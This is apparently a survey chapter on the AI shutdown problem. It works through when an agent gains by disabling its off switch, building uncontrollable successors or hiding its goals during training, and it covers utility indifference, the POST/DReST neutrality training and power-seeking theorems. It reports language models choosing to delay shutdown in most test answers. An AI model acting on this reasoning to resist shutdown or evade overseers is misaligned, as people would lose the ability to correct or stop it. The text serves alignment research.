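It may also be unclear what "I" refers to. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that resistance to shutdown depends on what counts as shutdown and on what the agent believes counts as shutdown. The agent could be a model, one running instance of it, or a single conversation. Closing a chat window ends the agent if the agent is the conversation, but not if it is the model.

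*How to Count AIs* proposes a legal entity, the A-corp, as the unit that survives. If an instance has the goal "I want to make users happy", the "I" would refer to the A-corp, which can outlast any instance. The law would then determine whether the A-corp has survived. The paper concedes that each instance may also care about its own survival, and a legal definition cannot by itself change what an instance has learned to value.

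*Eigenism* (2026) treats identity as a matter of degree. It asks whether a system that starts a thousand temporary copies and later shuts down 999 of them has killed 999 workers or closed redundant tabs. It proposes that the agent weight each entity's wellbeing by how closely that entity is connected to the agent's own pattern, and maximise the total. Survival then depends on whether the pattern continues, whatever hardware it runs on.

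The same weighting applies to the errand. If the robot values a copy's delivery at 90 per cent of its own, a copy certain to finish counts as a successor with σ = 0.9. That is below the 0.97 threshold, so the robot still gains slightly by disabling its switch. An agent can therefore care a lot about its copies and still have some reason to protect itself.

### Successors that defeat the purpose of shutdown

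An agent might also make its own successor instead of relying on one already in its environment. In 2008, Omohundro listed copying as a means of self-preservation, because a system with copies elsewhere survives the loss of any one of them.

Suppose the errand robot can spend one step building a copy that nobody can switch off and that always finishes the errand, with the usual 10 per cent risk of shutdown during that step. Building the copy raises the value of the five-step errand from 0.56 to 0.85, as much as disabling the switch would. If the copy finishes only 90 per cent of the time, the value is still 0.81. A penalty for touching the switch would not deter the robot, because it never touches the switch. After building a perfect copy, the robot has no reason to resist shutdown, but its owner can no longer stop the errand.

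Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues identified this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), where they tried to design an agent that accepts correction. They wanted a utility function that makes the agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause a press. The agent should also create only subagents and successors that obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

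The design uses two utility functions, one for the normal goal and one that rewards safe shutdown. The agent follows the normal function if nobody presses the shutdown button and the shutdown function if somebody does. *Utility indifference*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that this design is attractive because an agent that wants both the normal goal and safe shutdown should add a shutdown function to its own code if it finds none there. But, as in Thornley's theorem, an agent that prefers one outcome to the other has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

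Utility indifference removes that reason with a correction to the shutdown function. The correction adds the value the agent would have expected from the normal goal without a button press, and subtracts the value it expects from the shutdown function after one. Shutdown and normal operation then always have the same expected value. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any value to change the probability of a press through the kind of manipulation they consider first.

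The same proof implies that the agent will give up nothing to keep its successors under control. In their example, an agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site and can choose whether the machines obey the shutdown button. Suppose the version that obeys takes slightly longer to write, and that machines which keep running after a press are a disaster according to the shutdown function:

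| Software | Normal goal, if nobody presses | Shutdown function, if somebody presses | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 10 | −100 | +110 | 10 |
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 0 | +9.9 | 9.9 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button because the correction offsets its loss from the disaster. It would make the same choice even if the difference in the normal goal were a millionth and the disaster were a million times worse.

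Without the correction, the original problem returns. If the button has a 20 per cent chance of being pressed, software that ignores it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and software that obeys it is worth 0.8 × 9.9 = 7.92, so the agent makes the machines stoppable. But a press would now reduce the agent's total from 9.9 to 0, so it would give up almost 2 to make sure that nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues mention that another version of the technique, by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, avoids the failure with successors, but that version makes agents act as though they had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

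Soares and colleagues also doubt that designers can solve the problem by penalizing an agent for building other agents without shutdown buttons. The agent would have a reason to look for something that does the work of a successor without meeting the definition of one. Designers also can't tell it to preserve shutdown above all else, because it might then spend large amounts of resources repeatedly checking that it can still be shut down. Soares and colleagues think keeping successors under control conflicts with pursuing the normal goal in all other respects, because control always takes some time or effort away from that goal. They leave open how much of the normal goal an agent should give up.

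A later result suggests that adjusting a single reward function will not be enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a class of environments in which the agent may not see the full state, shutdown gives a reward of 0 forever, and the agent gets a positive reward for some outcomes that people consider catastrophic. The agent can also replace its rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any reward it could otherwise get. The paper states that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment in this class. The result covers only environments with these features, and it does not rule out a reward function that works in one particular environment.

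## Set the discount rate and the end of the episode

Most of the figures for the errand robot so far assume a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Changing γ does not change which states the robot's actions lead to, and a robot that is off still cannot deliver coffee, so the reachability claim does not depend on γ. Discounting changes only how much staying on is worth, and therefore how much the robot would give up to protect itself. The end of an episode also limits what staying on is worth, because no reward counts after it.

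### What impatience does to the incentive

For the single errand, disabling the switch is worthwhile when γ is greater than (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. With a 10 per cent risk of shutdown in each step and γ = 0.99, the shortest errand for which this holds takes 2 steps. At γ = 0.9 it takes 3 steps, and at γ = 0.5 it takes 8.

The gain shrinks much faster than these thresholds suggest. With eight steps left, disabling the switch gains the robot about 0.42 at γ = 0.99 but less than 0.0001 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.5, the gain is at most about 0.00012 however long the errand is, so almost any penalty for tampering would deter the robot.

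Designers could make agents impatient for this reason, but impatience lowers the value of all slow work. Suppose nobody will switch the robot off. It can make instant coffee in one step for a reward of 0.1, or fresh coffee in five steps for a reward of 1. At γ = 0.99, the fresh coffee is worth 0.95 and the instant coffee about 0.10. At γ = 0.5, the fresh coffee is worth 0.03 and the instant coffee 0.05, so the robot makes instant coffee.

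A discount factor can also represent a risk that the agent can't control. If an episode has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step, the chance that it is still running t steps from now is γᵗ. An agent that doesn't mind delay but faces this risk values future rewards exactly as a discounting agent does. The robot faces both this risk and the risk q of being switched off, so with γ = 0.99 and q = 0.1, each working step multiplies the value of the reward by 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. Disabling the switch removes only the risk of being switched off. The robot therefore has little reason to protect its switch if the episode is likely to end soon anyway, for example because its building will probably be demolished next week.

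### A robot that earns a reward for every step

Suppose the robot now earns 1 for every working step it completes, and the work never runs out. As before, a robot that is shut down during a step loses that step's reward. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected discounted total is

γ(1 − q) + γ²(1 − q)² + … = γ(1 − q) / (1 − γ(1 − q))

If it disables the switch first, it earns nothing in that step and gets through it with probability 1 − q. After that it earns 1 in every step, so its total is

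(1 − q)(γ² + γ³ + …) = (1 − q)γ² / (1 − γ)

Dividing both totals by γ(1 − q) and clearing the fractions shows that disabling the switch pays when γ²q > (1 − γ)². Taking square roots gives

γ > 1 / (1 + √q)

The square root comes from the h² in an equivalent form of the condition, qh² > 1, where h = γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) is the robot's horizon, the value of earning 1 in every future step. In each step, the robot has a probability q of losing a future worth about h, and the discounted number of steps in which this could happen is also h. Disabling the switch therefore saves about qh² and gives up one step's reward.

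| Risk of shutdown in each step | Average number of steps until shutdown | Disabling pays if γ is above | Horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.760 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.909 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.969 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.990 | 100 |

At a risk of 1 per cent per step, a horizon of just over 10 steps is enough to make disabling the switch worthwhile, although shutdown is on average 100 steps away. This is because shutdown could come at any step, and the robot has to give up only one step's reward to remove the risk. If disabling the switch took five steps, γ would have to be above about 0.963, which is a horizon of 26 steps.

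The gain from disabling the switch is small near the threshold and large well above it. At a risk of 1 per cent and γ = 0.9, the robot gets about 8.2 by working and 8.0 by disabling the switch first, so it chooses to work. At γ = 0.99, it gets about 49 by working and 97 by disabling the switch first.

As γ approaches 1, the smallest risk that justifies one protective step approaches zero. Some general results about shutdown also depend on a high γ. Krakovna and Kramar's comparison between a shutdown state and states that the agent can revisit requires a sufficiently high γ. A passage from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, quoted in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), concerns average-optimal agents and γ close to 1.

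### An episode of fixed length

A designer can also limit the agent's horizon by ending the episode. Suppose the robot still earns 1 for each completed step, without discounting, but only the first H steps count. Leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)ᴴ)/q, and disabling it first is worth (1 − q)(H − 1). Disabling the switch therefore pays when

H − 1 > (1 − (1 − q)ᴴ) / q

With q = 0.01 and H = 14, the left side is 13 and the right side is 13.13, so the robot should work. With H = 15, the left side is 14 and the right side is 13.99, so it should disable the switch. In a 15-step episode, a robot that leaves the switch alone has an 86 per cent chance of finishing, and disabling the switch would raise its expected total by less than 0.01. In a 100-step episode, its expected total is about 63 if it works and 98 if it disables the switch first. Tampering becomes worthwhile at 6 steps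 if the risk is 10 per cent, and at 46 steps if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

The same calculation applies partway through an episode, with H as the number of steps left. If the robot first gets access to its switch when 14 steps remain, it should leave the switch alone, even in an episode of 1,000 steps. The state therefore has to include the time remaining.

For the single errand, a deadline can remove the incentive completely. Suppose the errand takes n working steps and the coffee counts only if it arrives within n steps. A robot that spends a step on the switch can't finish in time, so it goes straight to work however high the risk is.

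A single spare step restores the incentive to disable the switch. If the ten-step errand with a 5 per cent risk has a deadline of eleven steps, disabling the switch again raises the chance of success from 60 to 95 per cent. The designer therefore has to leave less spare time than the robot would need for tampering. But real errands vary in length, and a deadline with no slack will also make the robot fail when something briefly delays it, such as a person standing in the kitchen doorway.

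Unlike a scheduled shutdown, a deadline can remove the robot's reason to stay on. The robot whose owner switched it off after ten steps had a reason to disable the switch when its errand took eleven, because late coffee still counted. If coffee delivered after step ten is worth nothing, the robot gains nothing by staying on past that step. This assumes the robot can't move the deadline. If it could persuade its owner to accept late coffee, it might have a reason to do so.

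### Episodes that end and training that stops

Reinforcement learning agents often train in short runs, with the environment reset after a fixed number of steps. The reset may be the real end of the task, or it may only give the agent more varied experience of a task that would otherwise continue. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argued in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that confusing the two makes agents learn the wrong thing.

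In one of their experiments, an agent moved around a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost it 1, and each run lasted at most three steps. The same short runs led to three different policies:

| How the agent treated the three-step limit | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| As the end of the task, with the time remaining included in the state | Go to the nearest reward if there was time, and otherwise stay still |
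| As the end of the task, without knowing the time remaining | Go to the nearest reward even if there was not enough time |
| As an interruption of a task that continues | Go to the larger reward from anywhere |

An agent that treats the time limit as a real end has no reason to look after itself beyond that point. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, the one-legged robot, to travel as far as possible in 300 steps and let it observe the time remaining. It learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which they call a "photo finish", and would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

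A real end also makes an agent more willing to risk ending the episode early. In another of their examples, a car is stuck behind slow traffic. Waiting has a 50 per cent chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance, but also a 10 per cent chance of a collision that ends the episode. Suppose the car is one place from its exit and stays where it is if it neither advances nor crashes. With one step left, it should overtake, because that gives it the better chance of reaching the exit. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if it hasn't moved. This succeeds 90 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for overtaking immediately.

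For a task that continues, Pardo and colleagues correct the learning rule at each reset. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state by adding the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next state, which is known as bootstrapping. There is no next state to estimate when a task really ends, but when it is only interrupted, Pardo and colleagues still add the discounted estimate for the last state the agent reached.

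For example, a robot that is certain to stay on and earns 1 in every step has a future worth 100 when γ = 0.99 and the next reward is counted in full. If the reset is a real end, the last step before it is worth only 1. If the algorithm bootstraps past the reset, that step is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The values of earlier states depend on those of later ones, so bootstrapping at the reset restores the long horizon throughout the run.

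Using this correction, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper in runs of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a task where a ball had to push a cube to one target after another, they trained the agent in runs of 50 steps and tested it over 1,000, where it did far better than an agent that treated each reset as the end.

Short training runs therefore do not guarantee that an agent will have a short horizon. Suppose the robot that gets a reward of 1 per step faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown and trains in runs of ten steps. If each run is a complete episode, disabling the switch never increases its total reward, because the threshold is 15 steps. If the algorithm bootstraps past each reset with γ = 0.99, the robot's horizon is 99 steps and disabling the switch almost doubles its total. Anyone testing the self-preservation argument against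 a trained agent needs to know which rule the training code used. Even an agent trained with bootstrapping may not have learned the long-run values accurately. Pardo and colleagues warn that bootstrapping needs reliable estimates, which an agent may not get from short runs that always start in the same place.

Programmers could apply the same correction to shutdown. Pardo and colleagues say that their method works for any kind of interruption, not only time limits. If the algorithm treated a press of the off switch as an interruption and bootstrapped past it, the robot would learn to value working as though nobody had pressed the switch. With γ = 0.99, it would estimate that working is worth 99 and disabling the switch first is worth 98, so it would leave the switch alone. This protects only against an incentive learned through those estimates. An agent that worked out that pressing the switch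 stops all further work could still find a reason to prevent it.

### Whether a trained agent's goals end with the episode

A designer decides which rewards count, but training may produce an agent whose goals extend beyond those rewards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines an episode roughly as a period of time such that training doesn't actively penalise a model for ignoring what happens afterwards. People often use the word more loosely. They might call a single game of chess an episode, but it doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition if training also penalises a model for how its play affects later games.

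His definition leaves open whether the model will ignore what happens afterwards. Suppose designers train a robot on separate ten-step errands. It might learn the goal "deliver this cup within ten steps" or "get as much coffee as possible delivered in this building". If both goals lead to the same behaviour on every errand, they earn the same reward. But only the second goal would give the robot a reason to resist shutdown after the errand, because it could still deliver more coffee.

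Carlsmith calls goals of the second kind beyond-episode goals, and he worries about how they would affect an agent's behaviour during training. In an example he takes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, designers are training a robot to go to place A, but it wants to go to place B. Two training episodes are followed by three episodes in which nobody modifies the robot. If it goes to B in the first episode, the designers change it so that it always goes to A. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can then go to B three times.

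A robot that cares only about the current episode goes to B at once, and its designers find the problem. If it instead counts every visit to B equally, it gets 1 by going there at once and 3 by waiting, so it hides its goal. If each episode of delay multiplies the value of a visit by a discount factor of 0.5, waiting is worth only 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 0.44, and the robot goes to B at once. Waiting becomes the better choice when the discount factor is above about 0.68.

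The example assumes that designers stop modifying the robot at a definite point. Carlsmith expects that developers will often keep training models after release, so he thinks it matters more whether a model can escape human control than whether its training has officially ended. He also stressed in 2023 that the example was hypothetical, because nobody had yet found this kind of behaviour arising naturally in an AI system. Hopper shows that an agent can learn from short runs to act over a much longer period, but its designers wrote that longer period into the learning rule, so it is not an example of a goal extending beyond the episode by accident.

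### Agents trained not to care when they stop

One response is to put a time limit into the goal itself. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions Dalrymple's (2022) proposal for time-bounded utility functions, which would make an agent prefer to shut down after a certain period. Its experiments instead follow Thornley's proposal to train agents that have no preference about when they shut down.

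Thornley's condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one possible course of an agent's operation, from its start to its shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random, though not necessarily with equal probabilities.

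In Thornley's example of short and long runs with different numbers of discoveries, an agent that can rank every pair of outcomes must prefer one run to the other in at least 30 of the 36 comparisons between a short run and a long one. A POST agent has no preference in any of the 36, but it still prefers five discoveries to three when the runs are equally long.

No single scale of value can produce this pattern. If a long run with three discoveries had the same value as a short run with three, a short run with five would be better than both. But a POST agent has no preference between the long run with three discoveries and the short run with five. Its preferences are incomplete, so Thornley's second theorem, which assumes complete preferences, does not apply to it.

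When the length of a run is uncertain, POST is meant to lead to a further condition, Neutrality. A neutral agent will not accept a worse result at any given length to shift probability from one length to another. Thornley proves that Neutrality follows from POST and some other conditions. A stronger version, Neutrality+, requires the agent to maximise expected utility as if it could not affect the probability of each length.

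The errand robot shows how this removes the reason to tamper. Suppose its errand takes five steps, its battery lasts for twenty, and tampering makes the switch less reliable without disabling it. The robot could stop after any number of steps up to twenty, whether or not it tampers. If it stops after fewer than five steps, it gets no coffee either way. If it stops after exactly five, tampering means it gets no coffee, and if it stops later, tampering only delays the coffee. A neutral robot therefore goes straight to work, whatever γ and q are. An ordinary robot might tamper because that makes longer runs more likely.

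### The DReST reward and its results

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward function for training agents to satisfy POST, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through the same small environment many times and gets less reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as possible in the time it has.

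In the version that Cullen and colleagues use, the reward for collecting a coin of value c on the i-th attempt is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most coins the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m means a perfect short run and a perfect long run start out with the same reward, even if the long run yields many more coins.

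Suppose there are two lengths, λ = 0.9, and the agent collects everything it can each time. It earns 1 on the first attempt and, on the second, about 0.95 if it repeats the first length or 1.05 if it switches. Over 32 attempts, an agent that always chooses the same length earns about 15.9, while one that chooses each length with probability 0.5 earns about 32.7 on average.

Cullen and colleagues tested agents in small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. In their example, the agent has two steps by default, enough to reach a coin worth 2. Pressing the button gives it a third step, enough to reach a coin worth 4. They measure *neutrality* and *usefulness*. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l). With two possible lengths, it ranges from 0 if the agent always chooses the same one to 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness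 is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those it could reach in a run of the length it chose.

They trained agents for 100 million steps with two common learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and then tested them on 200 grids based on designs that were not used in training. An agent trained on the default reward simply earned the value of each coin. These are the scores as given in the October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents*:

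| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were 11 and 17 per cent more useful by this measure than the default agents. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely, since the default agents did better on those grids. The neutrality scores are further from an even choice than they may look, because an agent that chose one of two lengths 79 per cent of the time in every grid would also score about 0.75.

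The update also replaces the paper's earlier tests on language models, because those results depended partly on the order of the answer options. Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 8 to 20 billion parameters on written scenarios in which a model chooses when it will shut down and how good its work will be, then gave them a new kind of choice. In one scenario, a model has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, with work scoring 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, with work scoring 9. By taking time to write a script, it can cut the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but the scores fall to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximises expected score writes the script. A neutral model does not, because the script makes the work worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

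The table gives the percentage of answers in which the models accepted worse work to delay shutdown. The last two columns come from a second test in which the gain in expected score was small.

| Model | Default reward | DReST | Default reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
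| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

Before any fine-tuning, the four models chose to delay shutdown in 80 to 99 per cent of answers on the main test. This suggests that the models readily apply the logic of the prevention claim when a prompt sets out the numbers, but it does not show that they have beyond-episode goals, because each scenario scores only one piece of work. DReST lowered the rate in every model, but all four still gave up quality to delay shutdown in about two thirds of their answers or more. The improvement does not seem to be only random noise, because the DReST models still influenced shutdown 95 to 100 per cent of the time when doing so improved the work at one or more lengths and made it worse at none.

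Neutrality also leaves open the problem of successors. The discussion published with the update includes a reply conceding to a reader that POST does not guarantee that an agent won't create subagents if doing so looks worthwhile at every length. According to the same reply, exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and the agent would not give up anything to hide them to avoid an early shutdown.

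### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutral agents give up useful work. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. A standard agent presses the button and collects both coins in the grid. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time. Both agents count as maximally useful because each collects as much as it can in the time it has.

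Suppose the coins are worth 2 and 4, and only the smaller one can be reached in two steps. The standard agent always collects 6, while the neutral agent collects 6 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 4. If the larger coin is worth 1,000 instead, the averages are 1,002 and 502. As Thorstad points out, the loss has no upper limit, because the neutral agent chooses at random however much the longer run would yield. As a share of what the longest run yields, the loss is at most half when there are two lengths, but it rises to about nine tenths when there are ten equally likely lengths and almost all the value is in the longest run.

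Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he is jailed, he would rather have kept the money. His mistake is to treat jail as fixed when paying makes it less likely. The neutral agent likewise treats the length of its run as fixed, even when its actions could change that length.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this loss and say the expected number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. But in their example, an agent could score well on that measure only by always choosing the longer run, and they think an agent with that preference might resist shutdown. They therefore accept the loss to get an agent without that preference. They also cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, and plan to test it.

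The loss depends on where the agent works. Thorstad's agent can choose the exact length of its run, and in that case POST requires it to choose at random. In most real settings an agent can only make a longer run more likely, and a neutral agent then works normally but won't give anything up for extra time. That refusal is still a loss if extra time is worth having. A neutral robot might refuse to use a working step to recharge its battery, because for any given run length it would do better to use that step on the errand. Its designers could have someone else charge it, or make recharging part of the task.

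Thorstad thinks that whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues intend POST as a failsafe for agents that turn out to have the wrong goals. The drawback mainly affects users of well-behaved agents, since nobody else loses anything when an agent achieves less of a harmful goal. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that POST would be a poor failsafe if training an agent to satisfy it reliably were as hard as giving the agent the right goals. Thornley expects training for POST to be easier, because the length of a run is simple to observe and reward.

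## Move from one goal to most goals

Each calculation so far gives the robot one goal and varies something else. The generality claim is about how many goals would lead to the same behaviour. Some goals, such as being off, are exceptions, so Turner and colleagues prove results about most reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and there are infinitely many such functions, so they first need a way of counting them.

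### Counting by swapping rewards

Suppose a robot can spend the rest of time in one of three states: waiting by the table, waiting in the cupboard, or off. It gets its state's reward at every step, and the three rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being off is best in two of the six possible arrangements, the ones where the off state has a reward of 3.

We can compare off with the table without listing the arrangements. If off has a higher reward than the table in one arrangement, swapping those two rewards gives an arrangement in which the table has the higher reward. Different arrangements stay different after the swap, so the table has the higher reward in at least as many arrangements as off does. This works for any three numbers.

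Turner and colleagues call all the rearrangements of a reward function its *orbit*. They say that one action is optimal at least as often as another for *most* reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour the first as the second. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because an even split satisfies it. If the first action also has extra options, they prove that the reverse statement is false, so at least one orbit has a strict majority. Some orbits still have no strict majority, such as when every state has the same reward and all actions tie.

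### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The paper's main example has eight states. From the starting state, an agent can enter the left room, enter the right room, or shut down permanently. Each room has an entrance that leads to an upper and a lower spot. The agent can move between the two spots but can't return to the starting state. It can stay at either spot in the right room, but only at the lower spot in the left room, because it must move back down from the upper one.

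If we match each state on the left with its counterpart on the right, the agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, and it can also settle at the upper spot. Going left allows four visit distributions, and going right allows six, including copies of those four. Whenever a reward function makes left better than right, swapping the rewards of the two rooms makes right better than left. Going right is therefore optimal at least as often as going left, whatever the discount factor.

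The theorem doesn't give the size of the majority, but we can calculate it for one natural case. Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Let u be the reward for being off. Shutdown is best if u beats everything else the agent could do for ever:

- Both spots on the right must pay less than u, which has probability u².
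- On the left, the lower spot must pay less than u, and so must the average of the two spots, since the agent can alternate between them. This has probability 3u²/2 if u is at most ½, and 2u − ½ − u²/2 if u is higher.

Multiplying the two probabilities and averaging over all values of u gives 3/320 + 217/960 = 113/480, or about 24 per cent. Each state on the right is as likely to be best as the shutdown state, so going right is twice as likely to be best as shutting down.

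| First move | States in which the agent can stay | Share of reward functions for which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 47% |
| Left | 1 | 29% |
| Shut down | 1 | 24% |

Left does a little better than shutdown only because the agent can also alternate between the two spots there.

### From resting states to shutdown

A resting state is one where the agent can stay for ever if it chooses. Corollary 6.14 of Turner and colleagues' paper concerns average-optimal policies, which maximise long-run average reward. If an agent can reach at least two resting states, then for most reward functions these policies are at least as likely to end up somewhere other than a given resting state as to end up in it. The proof again uses a swap, this time of the rewards of two resting states.

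The corollary treats all resting states alike. Average-optimal robots tend not to end up switched off, but they also tend not to end up idling for ever in the exact centre of a room. They may still pass through the centre on the way to somewhere else, whereas they can't leave the off state once they enter it. Any policy that ends up elsewhere must therefore avoid the off state entirely, so average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. This step doesn't assume that being off yields low reward.

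Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but allowing any reward function. In one position, going left runs the player into a ghost and leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes open. For most reward functions, an average-optimal player doesn't go left, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score.

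With more resting states, the majority can be much larger than in the two-room example. Suppose a robot can settle in one shutdown state or in any of 99 others, and all 100 rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to be best, so shutdown is best for 1 per cent of reward functions. The corollary alone guarantees only that shutdown is not best for most reward functions. The 1 per cent figure comes from using all 99 possible swaps.

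This result is about immediate shutdown. Suppose the robot can arrange a room in 50 ways, and the map has a separate off state for each arrangement. The robot then has 50 resting states where it is on and 50 where it is off, so an off state is best for half of all reward functions. But shutting down immediately leads only to the off state with the room as it is now, which is best for 1 per cent of reward functions. Most goals therefore give this robot a reason to stay on until it has arranged the room, and about half give it a reason to shut down afterwards.

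Average reward also makes preventing shutdown look easier to justify than it did for the errand robot. A robot with a working switch and a constant risk of shutdown will certainly be turned off eventually, so its long-run average equals the reward in the off state. If any other resting state it can reach gives more reward, disabling the switch raises its average. This holds whatever the size of the risk, and even if disabling the switch causes a delay or a one-off penalty, because a finite loss doesn't change an average taken over infinite time. A finite gain doesn't change it either, so the errand robot's single reward of 1 for delivering coffee has no effect on its average. The corollary is therefore uninformative about that errand, but it does apply to goals such as keeping coffee on the table.

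### What holds at every discount factor

Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems don't depend on average reward. They define an agent's POWER in a state as the value it could get from there on average, over a range of reward functions, if it acted optimally for each one:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest value the agent can get from the state s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect, and the first factor converts the total to a per-step value. With the uniform rewards used above, POWER is 1/2 in the shutdown state, where the agent gets the same random reward at every step. It is 2/3 at either spot in the right-hand room, which is the expected value of the higher of two random rewards.

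| Result | Where Turner and colleagues prove it |
|---|---|
| A state whose options include a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER, for most distributions of rewards | Every discount factor |
| An action whose options include a copy of another action's options is optimal at least as often, for most reward functions | Every discount factor, if the two sets of options are suitably separate |
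| Optimal policies tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run outcomes | Average reward only |
| Optimal policies tend not to end up in any one resting state, including shutdown | Average reward only |

A move to a state with more POWER isn't always optimal for more reward functions. In one of the paper's examples, a move to a state with POWER 3/4 is optimal for only a third of uniformly drawn reward functions, and a move to a state with POWER 2/3 is optimal for the other two thirds. This can happen because POWER depends on how much reward the agent can get, while the share of reward functions depends only on which move is best.

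In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad treats the second result in the table as if it covered shutdown. He infers that shutdown comes last in the two-room example at every discount factor, although he acknowledges in a footnote that Turner and colleagues reach their conclusion about shutdown through Corollary 6.14. The theorem ranks the right room above the left, but it can't rank either room above shutdown because neither contains an exact copy of the shutdown option. An agent that shuts down is in its final state after one step, whereas an agent that enters a room must first spend a step in the entrance.

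The ranking can fail. One example sets γ = 0.5 and assigns the rewards −1, −10, −100 and so on, down to −10,000,000, to the eight states in every possible order. Shutdown is best in 48 per cent of the orders, right in 32 per cent and left in 20 per cent. The entrance is one more state that might have a very negative reward, and at γ = 0.5 it has as much weight as all later steps combined. If only average reward counts, the entrance has no weight and shutdown is best in 25 per cent of the orders.

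For any one reward function, policies that are optimal at a discount factor γ close enough to 1 also maximise average reward, but how close γ has to be depends on the reward function. Turner and colleagues leave a general result for γ near 1 to future work, so the corollary doesn't automatically apply to a robot with γ = 0.99.

### Goals that fit what happened in training

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives an agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function. They consider only "training-compatible" goals, those for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. This excludes most of the reward functions in an orbit, because they would have made the agent behave differently in training.

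One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit that training. When researchers moved the coin after training, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown setting, a trained agent arrives in a new situation where one action is certain to shut it down. It has never visited the shutdown state or any other state it can reach from this situation. Rewards in these states had no effect on the reward it received in training, so the paper treats goals that differ only in those rewards as equally compatible with its training.

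Suppose the agent's goal makes shutdown optimal. Pick another state that the agent could visit repeatedly, and let V be the discounted number of visits to it. The agent visits the shutdown state only once, so for shutdown to be optimal, its reward must be at least V times the other state's reward. If V is greater than 1, swapping the two rewards reverses the choice, because the agent can now collect the larger reward V times.

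If n states pass this test, each goal that favours shutdown can be turned into n different goals that favour avoiding it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This minimum is 50 per cent if n = 1, 90 per cent if n = 9, and 99 per cent if n = 99.

The discount factor determines how many states pass. If the agent first reaches a state at step k and then stays there, V = γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ), so the state passes if γᵏ⁻¹ > 1 − γ.

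| Step at which the agent first reaches the resting state | Discount factor must be above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

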